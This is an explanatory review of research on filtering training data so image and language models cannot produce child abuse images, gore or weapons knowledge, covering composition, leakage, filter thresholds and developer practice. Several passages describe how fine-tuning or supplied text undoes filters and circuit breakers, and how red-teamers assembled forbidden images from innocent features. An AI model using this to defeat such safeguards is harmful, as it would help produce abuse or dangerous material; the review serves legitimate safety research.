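A filtered model could have produced a picture of a child wearing glasses in several ways. It could have learned about children from images of them that the filter missed and about glasses from pictures of adults, then combined the two. Some of the missed images may have shown children wearing glasses, in which case the model didn't need to combine anything. It could also have made an adult look slightly younger than any adult in its training data.

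The text encoder is another possible source. Creţu and colleagues trained only the denoiser from scratch, as developers often do, and used an existing text encoder and image decoder. Both had learned from data that wasn't filtered this way. The encoder may have represented "child" as something like "small, young person", and the denoiser could have learned to depict some of those traits from images of adults alone.

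Comparing the two datasets doesn't settle how much the leaked images contributed. The LAION-Face model trained on about 53 times as many leaked images as the CC3M model, and they made up more than three times as large a share of its data. Yet its success rate was only about 30%, compared with 23% for the CC3M model. This could mean that leaked images were not the main source of the models' success, or that 9,800 were already enough and another half a million added little. LAION-Face is also larger overall and consists entirely of pictures with faces, either of which could have improved the model's drawings of people.

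Training a series of models on fewer and fewer leaked images would be more informative. If leakage is the cause, Q should rise steeply as the last few hundred are removed.

The result matters to developers whichever explanation is right. To follow the advice to separate the two kinds of image, a developer must be able to remove one of them, but the best automatic filter in the study left thousands of examples behind. The experiment is good evidence against relying on such a filter alone, but it provides little evidence about what a perfect filter would achieve.

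### A character invented after training

Creţu and colleagues therefore tested a concept that could not have leaked. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, to generate Sprigatito, a green cartoon cat from a Pokémon game that came out that November. Because the character appeared after the model was trained, the model behaves as if someone had filtered Sprigatito perfectly from all its training data, including the text encoder's.

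Researchers prompted the model with the name Sprigatito and 20 written descriptions of the character, using each description five times. None of the pictures showed Sprigatito. This favours the sceptics, because the model had learned about cats, cartoons and the colour green, and the descriptions specified how to combine them. No examples could leak into the training data in this experiment, whereas the main experiment reached success rates of 23% and 30% when they did.

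However, the test is small. Even if the 100 attempts with descriptions had been independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 3%, which corresponds to a Q of 99. The attempts were not fully independent, since each description appeared five times. Park and colleagues also showed that a model may be able to draw something that ordinary prompts don't produce.

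The target was also unusually narrow. A picture counts as Sprigatito only if it matches one designer's drawing, so any other green cartoon cat is a failure, whereas many different pictures count as gore or as a child. Ordinary cats also don't gradually shade into one particular character, while a filter that removes children leaves adults of every age above 18. The test shows that a model may be unable to reproduce a specific design it has never seen, but a model that failed it might still draw a recognisable wound.

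Later fine-tuning undid most or all of the protection in both experiments. Creţu and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering offers limited protection when a company keeps its model private and none when it publishes the model's weights.

### How far glasses can stand in

The researchers chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take them for a child. Glasses were a reasonable choice for a first study, but they are easy to add to a picture because they are small, always sit in the same place, and leave the rest of the body unchanged. In that respect, they resemble the painting in Soiffer and colleagues' rooms more than the coffee table, which never appeared with a couch.

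Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the real case is more complex and that models may handle it differently. Their pictures all depended on visible faces and showed clothed people. They can't measure how much this matters because the only direct test would be illegal. A more demanding proxy would help, but a small research model might fail at it even without a filter, in which case the experiment would show nothing about filtering.

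The proxy also limits a claim they make about larger models. They describe the CC3M results as an upper bound on how hard it would be to produce abuse images with a model trained on more data, because filtering a larger dataset at the same recall misses more images of children, and training on more data usually produces a more capable model. This reasoning is convincing for glasses, but it extends to abuse images only if that combination is no harder to generate than the one with glasses, which the experiment could not test.

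They also argue that filtering should not aim to prevent every abuse image, because even human raters disagree about which pictures show a child. They suggest aiming instead for a model whose output offenders would not find useful. The shift towards older faces might count as partial success by that standard. But the US legal definition covers everyone under 18, so a developer could not treat a picture of a 15-year-old as acceptable.

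Researchers can study gore directly, without a proxy. Friedrich and colleagues generated hundreds of violent pictures and counted them with a classifier. The child-filtering study is useful for gore mainly because it shows how much a filter must remove to eliminate one part of a combination. Removing 94% of the pictures of exposed flesh from a collection of hundreds of millions of images would still leave many, and the filter would also remove pictures of cooking, medicine and butchery, as the child filter removed pictures of playgrounds.

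### Judging a model without generating images

Because of this legal obstacle, some researchers have looked for ways to assess a model without generating images. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note that even attempting to generate abuse images is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the purpose and even if the attempt fails. The team, which included researchers from Thorn, studied small add-on files that specialise an existing image generator and that people share on public websites. They wanted to find out, before a site distributes an add-on, whether it was trained on abuse images.

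Their method, Gaussian probing, gives the modified generator random noise and no prompt. The network then goes through its usual denoising steps, but the software never turns the result into an image. Instead, it records the activity H inside the network at each step t and averages it over all T steps and m samples of noise:

Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(noiseⱼ)

The result, Φ, is a list of numbers that describes how the add-on changes the generator's internal behaviour. A separate classifier, trained on add-ons of known origin, uses these numbers to classify a new add-on as harmful or not. The method is based on earlier evidence that diffusion models represent recognisable concepts in their internal activity, even before there is a picture.

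To develop the method lawfully, the researchers trained 1,000 add-ons on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography, using 1,024 noise samples for each. They varied the training settings so that the classifier could not rely on them instead of the content, and also tested it on datasets not used in its training. A simpler method, which used the add-on's raw weights, sometimes scored higher, but the researchers found that it was partly recognising which dataset an add-on came from. They then tested Gaussian probing on abuse-related add-ons, which they accessed through authorised organisations, and report that it detected them reliably.

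This could help websites screen uploads, but it doesn't address composition. The classifier is designed to detect signs that someone trained an add-on directly on prohibited material. Suriyakumar and colleagues deliberately exclude harmful abilities that arise in other ways, such as from merging models. A generator that had learned about children and adult content separately might be able to combine them without showing any of those signs.

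Extending the method to such a generator would require examples of models known to have gained the ability through composition, and of models known to lack it. Telling them apart requires either generating the images or trusting a proxy. Assessing models without generating images can therefore reduce how much prohibited material testers have to produce, but it still depends on already having reliable labels.

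### Who may test in the United Kingdom

The UK government is trying to make direct tests possible. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), it acknowledged that companies could not test whether an AI model would produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images without breaking the law or risking it. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that most companies had relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

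The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides a way around this. It received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Sections 111 and 112, in force since 29 June, allow a minister to create a legal defence for people the government authorises to test such technology. The defence can cover testing whether a tool was built or adapted to make prohibited material, and testing whether an ordinary tool could be used to make it. The second kind of test matters more here, because a general-purpose generator that combines two lawful concepts was not built to make prohibited material.

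Under the Act, the minister must first set out the defence in regulations, which Parliament must approve, and can then authorise individual testers. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make it a crime to break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, while AISI expects few organisations to qualify. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on the safeguards. The government does not appear to have made the regulations by late August 2026, so British developers were still waiting for the defence.

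The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, but that part was not yet in force in late August. A UK government factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It also says the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such tools to examine them.

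Once the regulations exist, a developer that has separated images of children from adult sexual content could have an authorised tester check whether the finished model still combines them. This would test the real case instead of the glasses. If the model combined them, the developer would not know whether it had composed the image or learned from examples the filter missed, unless someone had also checked the training data. If it did not, the result would apply only to the prompts tested.

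## Whether language models infer what was removed from their training text

A developer can delete every sentence that states a fact, but a language model might still infer it from other sentences that imply it. In one experiment, models named a city after training on its distances from other cities. Those models already knew the city and had only to recognise it, so the result is compatible with a second experiment, in which models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on questions about the removed topic.

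### Hints about an unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on 25,225 examples that gave the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the labelled one, so the model could not identify a labelled city from a close neighbour.

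Identifying the city requires combining a few examples. One distance places it on a circle around a known city, a second narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which point is correct. When asked which city a label stood for, the ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them.

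In another task, the models trained on inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions and could then write definitions for most of the simple ones. They were much worse at combining functions they had learned separately, beating the baseline by only 6% when applying one function after another and by 20% when adding or subtracting them. In the city task, the models predicted distances less accurately when the true value was below 2,000 km, a range absent from their training examples. Sethi and colleagues found a similar limit with circles.

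These results are impressive, but the experiment didn't test a filter. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A working filter would have removed the information about Paris itself, including its name, location and food. The hints were also unusually concentrated, with 5,045 examples per city in a narrow format and no irrelevant text between them.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects, because these would require much more complex reasoning. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now several generations old.

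### What models know after filtering

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could be relevant to weapons before training began. They drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents and deleted any training document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To measure the models' knowledge of the removed subject, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written to be harmless in themselves.

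Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, where chance is 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter version, they presented each option to the model separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance, with little or no loss on tests of other subjects.

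If the models had been good at inferring the missing biology from the biology they still had, they should have scored above chance. But filtering by a list of key terms is imprecise, and it must have removed many harmless documents that contained hints. GLIDE (filtered) similarly couldn't draw people after losing most of the pictures it might have used to assemble one. The experiment shows that broad deletion works, at least for models of this size, but it doesn't show whether deleting less text would also work.

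Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

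(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of the advantage over guessing therefore remained. Inference could explain it, but so could documents the filter missed or questions with guessable answers. Even the unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by picking the longest answer, so the test is a poor measure of what filtering removed.

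Text that filtering misses can also be as short as a phrase. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, some of which contained occasional French phrases. Someone who looked only at the list of documents might have concluded that the model had worked out French without seeing any.

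Rathi and Radford tested how much such fragments matter, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole medical documents with deleting individual medical tokens. After document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth.

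Much of what survived document filtering therefore probably came from leaked fragments. The comparison somewhat favours token filtering, which directly stops the model from being trained to make the predictions this measure depends on. But the filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and kept their performance in biology and other subjects.

These models were trained on plenty of biology but didn't infer medicine from it. One reason may be that exams test many facts that nobody can deduce. A drug's name or the outcome of a particular experiment doesn't follow from general principles the way a city's position follows from its distances to other cities. A filter is likely to work better on such facts than on conclusions that a careful reader could draw from the remaining text.

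### Relearning and looking things up

A model that scores at chance might still have the knowledge and fail to use it. Park and colleagues found such hidden abilities in image models. Fine-tuning is a good way to look for them in language models, because a little training should be enough to bring out something the model already knows.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the documents from which they had taken the key terms. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models lasted through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, which suggests that the knowledge was missing. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore it either. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text without changing the training data.

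The attack needed little computing, about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. They think an attacker would have more difficulty getting suitable text. The question sets and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

*DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as its test subject, found a much faster recovery. After filtering, its largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly a novel's worth, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. This measure may exaggerate what the model relearned, because much of predicting a medical paper is getting its vocabulary and phrasing right, which a model can learn to do without learning many facts. Still, the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* means that 300 million tokens can't be treated as the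 general amount of text needed to undo a filter.

Fine-tuning is often unnecessary, because a user can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions that anyone could answer after reading the summary of a specific scientific paper. With that summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it was missing. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

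### Larger models and older text

None of these experiments settles what a much stronger model would infer. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they were comparing filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size. The filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

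*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of filters that remove low-quality text, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. So a few documents on a prohibited subject that slip past the filter might teach a large model more than a small one.

Reasoning at length could matter more than model size. The models in *Connecting the Dots* had to answer without intermediate steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each conclusion to reach the next, much as the filtered models used a supplied summary. This would help only if the training data contained the facts the model starts from.

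Researchers can study this with models trained only on old text, because the developers have in effect removed everything written after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on text from before 1931. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge is no substitute, because it doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). The same paper notes that later knowledge can also leak into the training text when scanned pages are converted, because modern AI transcription software can insert present-day facts into old documents. Talkie's developers therefore used conventional software.

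So far, these models have shown little ability to predict later events. Talkie's output treats a second world war as unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Events became harder for the models to predict from around the date their training text ended.

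But wars and elections are poor tests of inference, because nobody could have deduced most of them. The 1913 study treats a correct answer about a later event as a sign of leakage, which is reasonable for a battle but would be a mistake for a scientific result that followed from evidence already in print. Asking a model for such results, after checking its training text for leaks, would be a much better test of whether it can reconstruct what a filter removed.

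### Facts, procedures and pictures

Filtered content can be easier to recover in text than in images because some facts follow from others. For example, a city's location can be worked out from its distances to three known places, even if no training text states the location. Permitted pictures don't determine what a wound looks like in this way, and a model that could describe a wound perfectly would still have to draw it.

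The need for accuracy favours the filter on text. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, all missing from the training data, and a model guesses each one correctly 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the whole procedure is right in

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

of attempts. A picture of a wound has far fewer parts that must be right, and each can take many forms. The cut can be on an arm or a face, and its shape can be anatomically wrong, but the picture may still be gory enough to break the rules.

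Repeated attempts also help a user less with text than with images. By the measure that Creţu and colleagues used, a 12% success rate means that 24 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone who wants a prohibited picture can look at all 24 and keep the one that worked, but someone who wants instructions for an unfamiliar procedure has no easy way to tell which of 24 different versions is correct. This would be less of an obstacle if the model could check its own steps or look them up.

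Filtering may also work better on some kinds of text than on others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not general tendencies such as writing toxic text. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Insults can take many forms, and a model can assemble them from ordinary words.

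Some images are precise targets too, such as the cartoon cat Sprigatito. Gore is a less precise target, closer to the insult, so the good results with filtered biology are a poor guide to what a gore filter can do. Those results may not even carry over to much of the text that developers remove in practice, because a sexual story, for example, doesn't have to get any particular fact right. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other "not safe for work" material out of a new language model's training text, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later.

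## How filters on training data should be set

The filter that left language models scoring no better than chance on biology questions deleted many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A developer who filters images for gore has to decide whether to cut as widely. This means choosing both what to remove, such as open wounds or all fighting, and the threshold at which the classifier flags an image. The two choices are easy to confuse. A filter meant to remove only open wounds can still delete many images if its threshold is low, because a classifier that catches nearly every open wound will also flag many pictures of ketchup.

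### What follows from each view

If a filtered model produces gore mostly because its filter missed some gory images, the developer should define gore narrowly and focus on raising the filter's recall. Removing images of boxing matches would achieve little, because the model learned to draw wounds mainly from the gory images that remained.

If models can combine what they learn from separate pictures, catching every prohibited picture isn't enough, and the filter must also remove some that the rules permit. A developer needs pictures of red liquid, meat and people, but could remove pictures of surgery and realistic stage make-up, which show how these parts fit together. This works only if the filter removes nearly all such pictures. Creţu and colleagues' filter caught 94% of the images of children in one dataset, and the model trained on the rest still drew children.

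If models barely extrapolate, a narrow filter with high recall is enough, as long as the developer leaves a margin. Sethi and colleagues' models could draw circles larger than any in training, by about a quarter of the training range. If the severity of injuries worked the same way, a developer who wants the model to generate no picture above 5 on a ten-point scale would have to delete every training picture above 4, since 4 × 1.25 = 5.

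Under all three views, a filter should catch nearly all of the worst images, so a developer can start there without settling the dispute. Only the composition view gives a reason to delete images that aren't violent.

### How the threshold fixes the worst image

A developer who keeps mild violence has to stop somewhere, and that point limits the most severe image the model trains on. With a perfect classifier, a threshold of 5 would leave nothing above 5. Real classifiers make errors, so the limit is higher. Suppose the score is the true severity plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the unfiltered data contain 100,000 images at each severity (the numbers are invented):

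| True severity | Images left with a threshold of 5 | Images left with a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97,700 | 84,100 |
| 4 | 84,100 | 50,000 |
| 6 | 15,900 | 2,300 |
| 7 | 2,300 | 135 |
| 8 | 135 | 3 |

If learning an injury takes the 200 to 600 images that Verma and colleagues estimated for a face or an artistic style, the model could learn injuries up to severity 7 with the higher threshold, but only up to 6 with the lower one. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the severity of the worst injury the model can learn, though that severity stays about two points above the threshold. The lower threshold also deletes more mild images, removing half of those at severity 4 instead of 16%.

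A ceiling on severity could fail in practice because a classifier may give a very low score to a kind of injury missing from its training data, and no practical threshold will catch that. The developer has to search for such misses separately, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. Many classifiers also score confidence that an image belongs to a category rather than its severity, so a sharp photograph of a nosebleed could score higher than a dark one of a severed hand. To set the ceiling, the developer needs a classifier trained on severity labels. Even then, the image generator might combine permitted parts into something worse.

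### From broad filters to specific ones

For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for sub-categories it considered particularly important, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The change enlarged the training dataset, so the score needed for deletion must have gone up, although OpenAI's statement that it "lowered the threshold" of the broad filters could suggest the opposite.

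OpenAI said it loosened the filter for DALL·E 3 to get more training data and to reduce bias against images of women, which DALL·E 2's filter had deleted too often. Both are good reasons, but they concern the old filter's drawbacks, not how much protection it gave. The evaluations OpenAI listed for DALL·E 3 covered racy images, demographic bias and public figures, but not violence, so nobody outside the company can tell whether keeping more mild violence in the training data made the model better at drawing gore.

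In a few edge cases, early versions of DALL·E 3 produced images that broke the rules, and OpenAI gives nudity in a medical context as an example. A model could learn to produce such images from medical pictures that a narrower filter, aimed only at pornography, leaves in the training data, although OpenAI did not trace the cause.

Relaxing the filters was easier to defend for DALL·E 3 than it would be for a model that anyone can download, because OpenAI also screened prompts and checked finished images. Those checks could block some of the content that the model learned to produce under the relaxed filters. A person who runs a downloaded model can switch such checks off.

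### What developers filter in 2026

Current developers describe their filters on sexual content in some detail and say much less about gore. Black Forest Labs says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it removes known child abuse images and several categories of nude and pornographic material from its training data. One reason is that a user might otherwise combine lawful features "into an unlawful composite image". The company mentions violence and gore only as categories it filters on its hosted services.

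The company's testing also focused on child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images. Before releasing its FLUX.2 models, it had an outside firm try nearly 4,000 prompts and image edits, some of which were designed to assemble a forbidden picture from innocent features. The published results combine all types of attack, so they don't show how often assembling a picture this way worked.

Several other developers also concentrate on sexual content:

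- In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says that safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive training content. Its only example is sexual content involving a minor.
- In OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company says it removes abuse images so that the model won't develop the ability to produce them.
- The French company Mistral AI warns that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, and commits to addressing the risk of having both in its training data.
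- Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes a broader rule, under which the company, which makes video generators, aims to train on no sexual content at all, whether it shows minors or adults.

Runway's rule follows most directly from the view that models compose, because it removes one part of the combination altogether.

Google's descriptions are more general. Google DeepMind reports "extensive filtering and data labeling" for its image generator Nano Banana 2, and the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions filtering training videos for compliance, safety and quality. For details of the image generator's training data, the *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the more general model on which it is based. A broad filter could do more harm with that design, because a model that interprets pictures as well as drawing them may need to recognise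 a wound, and removing pictures of wounds from the training data might weaken that ability too.

Some developers rely on their choice of sources to keep out unwanted content. A training summary from Getty Images describes a model by the company Bria that uses only commercially licensed data, whose suppliers must give warranties about the content. This should keep out most illegal material. It may be less effective against gore, since commercial image libraries can contain surgery and horror make-up.

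European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these include details about the removal of illegal content. But gore is often legal, so a developer can complete that part without mentioning it. Black Forest Labs reports in its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it trained FLUX 3 on more than a billion images and removed illegal or harmful content through "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering". It also used images generated by its earlier models, which raises the same doubt about indirect learning as the generated images in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment.

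AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 such summaries and found many of them vague or incomplete. Neither the FLUX 3 summary nor OpenAI's card gives the recall of a training filter, the most important figure if leakage is the main problem. Filter suppliers may not know or publish it either. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect previously unknown abuse images, and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses.

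### Training on everything, then removing a part

Filtering out a picture also removes the harmless information in it. A photograph of a man with a rifle, for example, shows how light falls on metal and how a hand grips an object. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to keep this information and discard only the rifle. They trained on all the images but designed the network to store what it learned about restricted concepts in a part that a developer can later remove.

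The developer first sorts the images into safe and unsafe. A language model then splits each caption into one text that names the subject and another that describes everything else. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" and "A dark object resting on sand".

The method changes the network's attention layers, which connect words in the prompt to places in the picture. Each layer has three branches with separate weights. The shared branch always runs and receives the description without the name. For an unsafe picture, the unsafe branch runs alongside it and receives the name, while for a safe picture the safe branch does this instead. The layer adds the results to x, its internal representation of the picture:

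x ← x + Δx(shared) + Δx(safe or unsafe)

Training on an example of a rifle therefore adjusts the shared and unsafe branches but not the safe branch. Before anyone uses the model, the developer deletes the unsafe branch. The software splits users' prompts in the same way and sends them to the two remaining branches.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues first demonstrated the idea with handwritten digits. They treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and only the unsafe digits had thick strokes in the training data. They split "a thick digit 9" into "a digit 9" for the unsafe branch and "a thick digit" for the shared one. After they removed the unsafe branch, the model did not draw 5 to 9, but it drew 0 to 4 with thick strokes, which it had seen only on the unsafe digits.

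### Dogs and everything else

The team then used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It treated 131 classes as safe, mostly dog breeds plus foxes and wild dogs, and restricted the other 869. The team trained several models from scratch, including three with a UNet, the type of denoiser used in early versions of Stable Diffusion. A separate classifier checked whether each generated picture showed the class requested in the prompt.

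| | Trained on everything | Trained on safe classes only | Pristine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes, named in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Restricted classes, described but not named | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Safe classes, named in the prompt | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Distance from real pictures of safe classes (lower is better) | 7.92 | 10.72 | 8.35 |
| Match between picture and full prompt, safe classes (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

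The Pristine model kept most of the quality gained from training on all the data, but generated almost no images of the restricted classes. When the researchers ran the unsafe branch instead of the safe one, the score for restricted classes rose to 0.42 and the score for safe classes fell to 0.04, so the restricted knowledge was largely in the unsafe branch, as they intended.

Four existing methods for suppressing concepts in a model already trained on all the data left scores between 0.07 and 0.30 for the restricted classes. The most effective one reduced the match between pictures and prompts for safe classes to 0.31, less than half the original value. Removing a concept after training was therefore less effective than isolating it during training, and the most effective removal method also did more damage to safe classes.

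The model trained only on safe classes is more informative about the dispute over generalisation than the Pristine model, which was trained on the restricted pictures. The safe-only model scored 0.02 on restricted classes, even though its frozen text encoder had learned words like "teapot" and "garbage truck" from unfiltered data. The encoder's representations of those words did not enable the denoiser to draw the objects. This supports the sceptic and makes the text encoder a less likely source of whole objects absent from the denoiser's training data.

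But this is an easy case for filtering. Photographs of dogs contain almost none of the parts of a garbage truck, so the model had nothing to compose one from. Photographs of permitted violence, however, contain much of what makes up a wound. ImageNet also assigns each photograph to one class, and those classes are much easier to separate than a bad graze and gore. And a filter that deletes 869 of 1,000 classes is far broader than the developer of a general-purpose generator would accept.

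A harder version of the test used 150 randomly chosen safe classes and restricted the other 850, so the permitted pictures now included close relatives of the restricted ones, such as other breeds of dog. The UNet trained only on safe classes still scored 0.04 on restricted ones, compared with 0.66 for the UNet trained on everything. This is better evidence for the sceptic, but the model was weak in general, scoring only 0.55 on the classes it was trained on. The classifier also required the exact class, so a dog of nearly the right breed counted as a failure, whereas gore is a much broader category.

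Another experiment supports composition. The researchers asked for dogs made of materials such as bronze and moss, which were common in the restricted pictures and rare in the safe ones, and measured how closely each result resembled a reference picture from a stronger generator. In a second type of network, the model trained on everything scored 0.77, the Pristine model 0.74 and the model trained only on safe classes 0.69. The Pristine model's shared branch had learned about bronze from restricted objects, and the model could apply that knowledge to dogs.

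### Why gore is harder to separate

That transfer is useful for bronze but a problem for gore, because gore is largely defined by how flesh looks and not, like a rifle, by the name of an object. Suppose a caption reads "a deep red gash with torn edges on a man's forearm". If the language model follows the instructions the researchers gave it for ImageNet, the unsafe branch receives "a gash" and the shared branch receives "a deep red object with torn edges on a man's forearm". The shared branch could then learn to draw what the developer wanted to remove, and a user could request it with the shared branch's wording.

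The test with described but unnamed classes is somewhat reassuring, because descriptions recovered almost nothing. But the safe branch in that test could draw only dogs and their relatives, and the pictures tended to come out as dogs. In a model filtered for gore, the safe branch would be able to draw arms and faces, which are needed to draw a wound.

A developer could also put the appearance of an injury into the restricted text. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues moved materials into the restricted text, the resemblance score for dogs in those materials fell from 0.71 to 0.68, so the way captions are split affects what transfers. For gore, the developer would have to decide which red, wet and torn textures to restrict, which is the same problem as choosing ingredients.

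The method also did less well on ordinary web images. The team trained models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million images, and restricted 11 categories that covered about 38% of them, including weapons, children, fictional characters and jeans. The model trained on all the images produced restricted content for 56.4% of the prompts that requested it, compared with 13.3% for the Pristine model and 5.9% for the model trained only on the unrestricted images. On a test of how well pictures follow harmless prompts, the three models scored 84.2, 82.3 and 79.3, in the same order.

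Pristine training therefore recovered about 60% of the loss on that test, but produced restricted content more than twice as often as plain deletion. The real gap may be smaller, because the judge rejected badly drawn pictures. The model trained on less data drew worse, so more of its pictures of restricted content may have gone uncounted. Sundara Rajan and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the restricted concepts back, which it might do quickly, since only the attention layers have separate branches and the rest of the network trained on every restricted picture.

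For now, a developer whose priority is to stop a model from generating a concept should delete images of that concept from the training data. Pristine training suits concepts where an occasional failure is tolerable and the deleted images would have been valuable, such as fictional characters or famous paintings.

### Setting the filter by category

The harm filtering does to a model depends on how much data it removes. Friedrich and colleagues deleted 1.2% of their images and measured no loss of quality. Deleting 38% of CC12M lowered a model's prompt-following score by about five points, and deleting 27% of a collection of faces made a model worse at drawing playgrounds. The benefit depends on the category of content. Friedrich and colleagues' filtering cut nudity by 40% but violence by only 9%, so a single setting for all prohibited content would be too strict for some categories or too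 lax for others.

Child abuse images are harmful enough to justify a very broad filter. Developers should remove every known abuse image and also either sexual content or images of children, because a model could combine the two to produce new abuse images. Images of children are easier to define than sexual content, but a general-purpose generator can do without pornography far more easily than without children. Runway's rule of removing sexual content is therefore more practical, as long as the filter catches nearly all of it, which developers should demonstrate by publishing the filter's recall.

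A low threshold is worthwhile for filtering adult nudity because the amount a model generates depends strongly on the amount in its training data. However, a low threshold also removes some acceptable art, medical images and pictures of women. A developer can reduce this loss by having people review flagged images from those groups and by giving more weight to the ones that remain, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2.

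A gore filter should define gore narrowly, as open wounds, severed limbs and exposed organs, and use a threshold low enough to catch nearly all such pictures, even if that causes many false alarms. The false alarms will include some pictures of surgery and realistic make-up. The developer should usually leave these out of the training data too, because they are the permitted pictures most likely to teach a model how a wound looks. The developer of a medical illustration generator would need to keep them and rely more on checking its output.

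There is less reason to delete fights, weapons and minor injuries. Deleting them would remove a large part of news, history, sport and film, but images of people, red liquid and meat would remain in the training data. No experiment has compared a broad violence filter with a narrow one, though, and the broad one might work better than this reasoning suggests. If models extrapolate only slightly, deleting injuries just below the prohibited level would be enough.

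Training filters should work better against hate symbols than against hateful scenes. A hate symbol is a specific design, so a narrow filter with high recall should make it harder to reproduce, just as Stable Diffusion could not draw a cartoon cat that was missing from its training data. A hateful scene often consists of ordinary people and objects whose meaning comes from how they are arranged, and no filter can remove every image of ordinary people and objects.

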